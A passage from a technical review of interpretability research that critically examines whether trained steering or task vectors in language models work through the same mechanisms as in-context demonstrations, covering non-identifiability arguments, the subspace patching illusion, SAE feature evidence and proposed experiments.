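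This could mean that each vector represents an operation, and that the model performs both. But the vectors could also combine if each only raised the scores of certain kinds of words. Suppose that for the query "actor", the model's scores are 5 for "actor", 4 for "actress", 4 for "acteur" and 3 for "actrice". One vector adds 3 to every French word and the other adds 3 to every feminine word. The scores become 5, 7, 7 and 9, so "actrice" has the highest score. The query determines the profession, and the vectors determine the language and gender. So composition fits the idea that trained vectors mostly represent the kind of answer, and Yang and colleagues link it to the structure of the label spaces.

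### Whether other vectors would work equally well

Even if repeated training gives similar vectors, very different ones might have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this is always the case. Let *J* be the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits with respect to the hidden state. For a small vector *v*, the logits change by about *Jv*. If δ is a direction with *Jδ* = 0, then

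$$J(v + \delta) = Jv + J\delta = Jv$$

so *v* and *v* + δ have the same effect to a first approximation. Any multiple of δ would work too, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors.

The algebra is correct, but it requires a direction δ that affects no logit on any prompt, and there may be few or none. If the vector is added after the last layer, for example, δ would have to be orthogonal to every row of the unembedding matrix, ignoring the final normalization. Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 such rows in 4,096 dimensions, and they probably span the whole space, in which case no nonzero δ would work. A two-label task such as SST-2 is much less restrictive, because many changes to the other logits leave the answer the same. Many vectors could therefore be equally accurate on SST-2 even if no two of them produce exactly the same logits.

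The experiments only weakly support the conclusion. Venkatesh and Kurapath extracted steering vectors for traits such as politeness in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, then added random directions orthogonal to them. Automatic classifiers usually found negligible differences in the traits, but they would also find little difference if neither the original nor the altered vector changed the trait much. When Venkatesh and Kurapath measured the logits directly, adding an orthogonal vector of the same length as the steering vector moved them 54% to 105% as much as steering had, so the two interventions were far from equivalent in their effect on the logits.

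They also measured where ordinary hidden states vary, to estimate how many directions have no effect. In Llama, the states for 200 prompts varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. This doesn't show that the other dimensions are inactive, because adding a vector along a direction can have a large effect even if hidden states rarely vary in that direction.

Training can also give similar vectors when many equivalent ones exist. The gradient for θ is $J^\top(p - e_y)$, and its component along δ is

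$$\delta \cdot J^\top(p - e_y) = (J\delta) \cdot (p - e_y) = 0$$

Plain gradient descent that starts from zero therefore never moves along δ, so every run ends without that component. (Adam can move along it, because it rescales each coordinate separately.) Five similar vectors are good evidence that training is stable, but weak evidence that no other vector would work. A stronger test would start each run from a different random vector, or penalize similarity to a vector from an earlier run, much as Khashabi and colleagues pulled soft prompts towards a chosen text.

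### Evidence that trained vectors act like demonstrations

Yang and colleagues argue that trained vectors "capture the essence of ICL" (in-context learning). Their main evidence is that the vectors move all three hidden-state measures (logit-lens accuracy, logit difference and task alignment) towards the values they have when the prompt includes demonstrations.

This evidence is weaker than it seems because all three measures depend on the labels. Anything that makes the model answer correctly must raise the correct label's score by the last layer, even if it works quite differently from demonstrations.

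Trained vectors also sometimes succeed where demonstrations fail, as in Jhingran's past-to-present task. A vector that faithfully copied the demonstrations' effect should have reproduced most of their failures. But the trained vector might still use the same later layers and give them a clearer signal of the task, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that it uses a different mechanism.

### The patching illusion

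*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that subspace patching can make a different mechanism look like the one a model normally uses. In this method, a researcher copies the component of a hidden state along one direction from one run into another. The output can change even if the model doesn't normally store the relevant information along that direction.

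Suppose that part of a hidden state has two numbers, (*a*, *b*). The first is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but the later layers ignore it because they get the sentiment from elsewhere. The second is always 0 in ordinary runs, but would raise the score of "positive" if it increased. Now patch the direction (1, 1)/√2 from a positive review into a negative one:

1. The positive review has the state (1, 0), so its component along the direction is 1/√2.
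2. The negative review has the state (−1, 0), so its component is −1/√2.
3. Copying the component adds √2 times the direction, which is (1, 1).
4. The patched state is (0, 1), and the model's output moves towards "positive".

Because *a* has no effect on the output, the patch works only by activating *b*, which never varies in ordinary runs. The patched direction still seems to represent sentiment, since it distinguishes the reviews and changes the output.

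A trained vector can do this even more easily, because it doesn't have to distinguish the reviews. The gradient is nonzero along *b* whenever *b* affects the loss, even if the model never uses *b*. Extracted vectors are less prone to this problem because they come from states the model produced, but adding one to an unrelated state could still have effects that don't occur in normal runs.

The SAE features that make up Kharlapenko and colleagues' trained vectors should mostly be directions the model uses, because an SAE learns its features from ordinary hidden states. In prompts with demonstrations, about 90% of the activation of the task-execution features falls on the arrows, where task vectors are thought to form. Kharlapenko and colleagues also found "task-detection" features on the answers, such as one for gerunds. Removing these made the matching execution features much less active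 in most tasks. These results are fairly good evidence that the execution features take part in ordinary in-context learning.

Some of the evidence is unfavourable. When Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted execution features in prompts with 32 demonstrations, the damage was much less specific to one task than the improvements from adding them. Subtracting features with no particular connection to a task also lowered accuracy substantially.

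### Tests that could separate the explanations

The simplest test is to measure the cosine similarity between a trained vector and an extracted one for the same task and layer. The extracted vector should be the shift that demonstrations cause, not the whole hidden state, because the part that doesn't depend on the demonstrations would distort the comparison. High similarity would support a shared mechanism, but low similarity would be hard to interpret because part of either vector may have little effect on the output.

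Comparing the changes the two vectors cause in later layers partly avoids this problem. Peng and colleagues ran a version of this test on LIVE and found high similarity, but they had trained LIVE to match in-context predictions. The same comparison on their vectors trained only on correct answers would be more relevant to a free task vector.

A more direct test for dormant directions is to split the trained vector. One would collect the shifts that demonstrations cause on many prompts, find the directions in which those shifts are large, and write

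$$\theta = \theta_{\text{normal}} + \theta_{\text{rest}}$$

where $\theta_{\text{normal}}$ lies in the span of those directions. Each part can then be injected separately. If $\theta_{\text{normal}}$ keeps most of the accuracy, the vector probably works through directions that demonstrations also use. If only $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ works, the illusion is a serious concern. The test needs thousands of varied prompts, since 200 shifts can span at most 200 dimensions and would leave most of the space in $\theta_{\text{rest}}$ by default.

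Ablation could show whether the later layers process a trained vector and demonstrations in the same way. One could remove the key heads that Yang and colleagues identified with a trained vector in place, this time with demonstrations in the prompt and no vector. Only heads after the injection are suitable, because the earlier heads that build a function vector could become unnecessary once a trained vector replaces their output, even if the later layers work normally.

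The comparison also needs control tasks, because removing heads that help produce any answer would damage both methods. Kharlapenko and colleagues used such controls for ordinary in-context learning. They removed the SAE features most important to one task until it kept only 30% of the performance those features support. The other tasks that got worse were mostly related ones. If removing the same features disabled a vector trained for that task but not vectors trained for other tasks, this would be strong evidence that the vector and the demonstrations share a mechanism.
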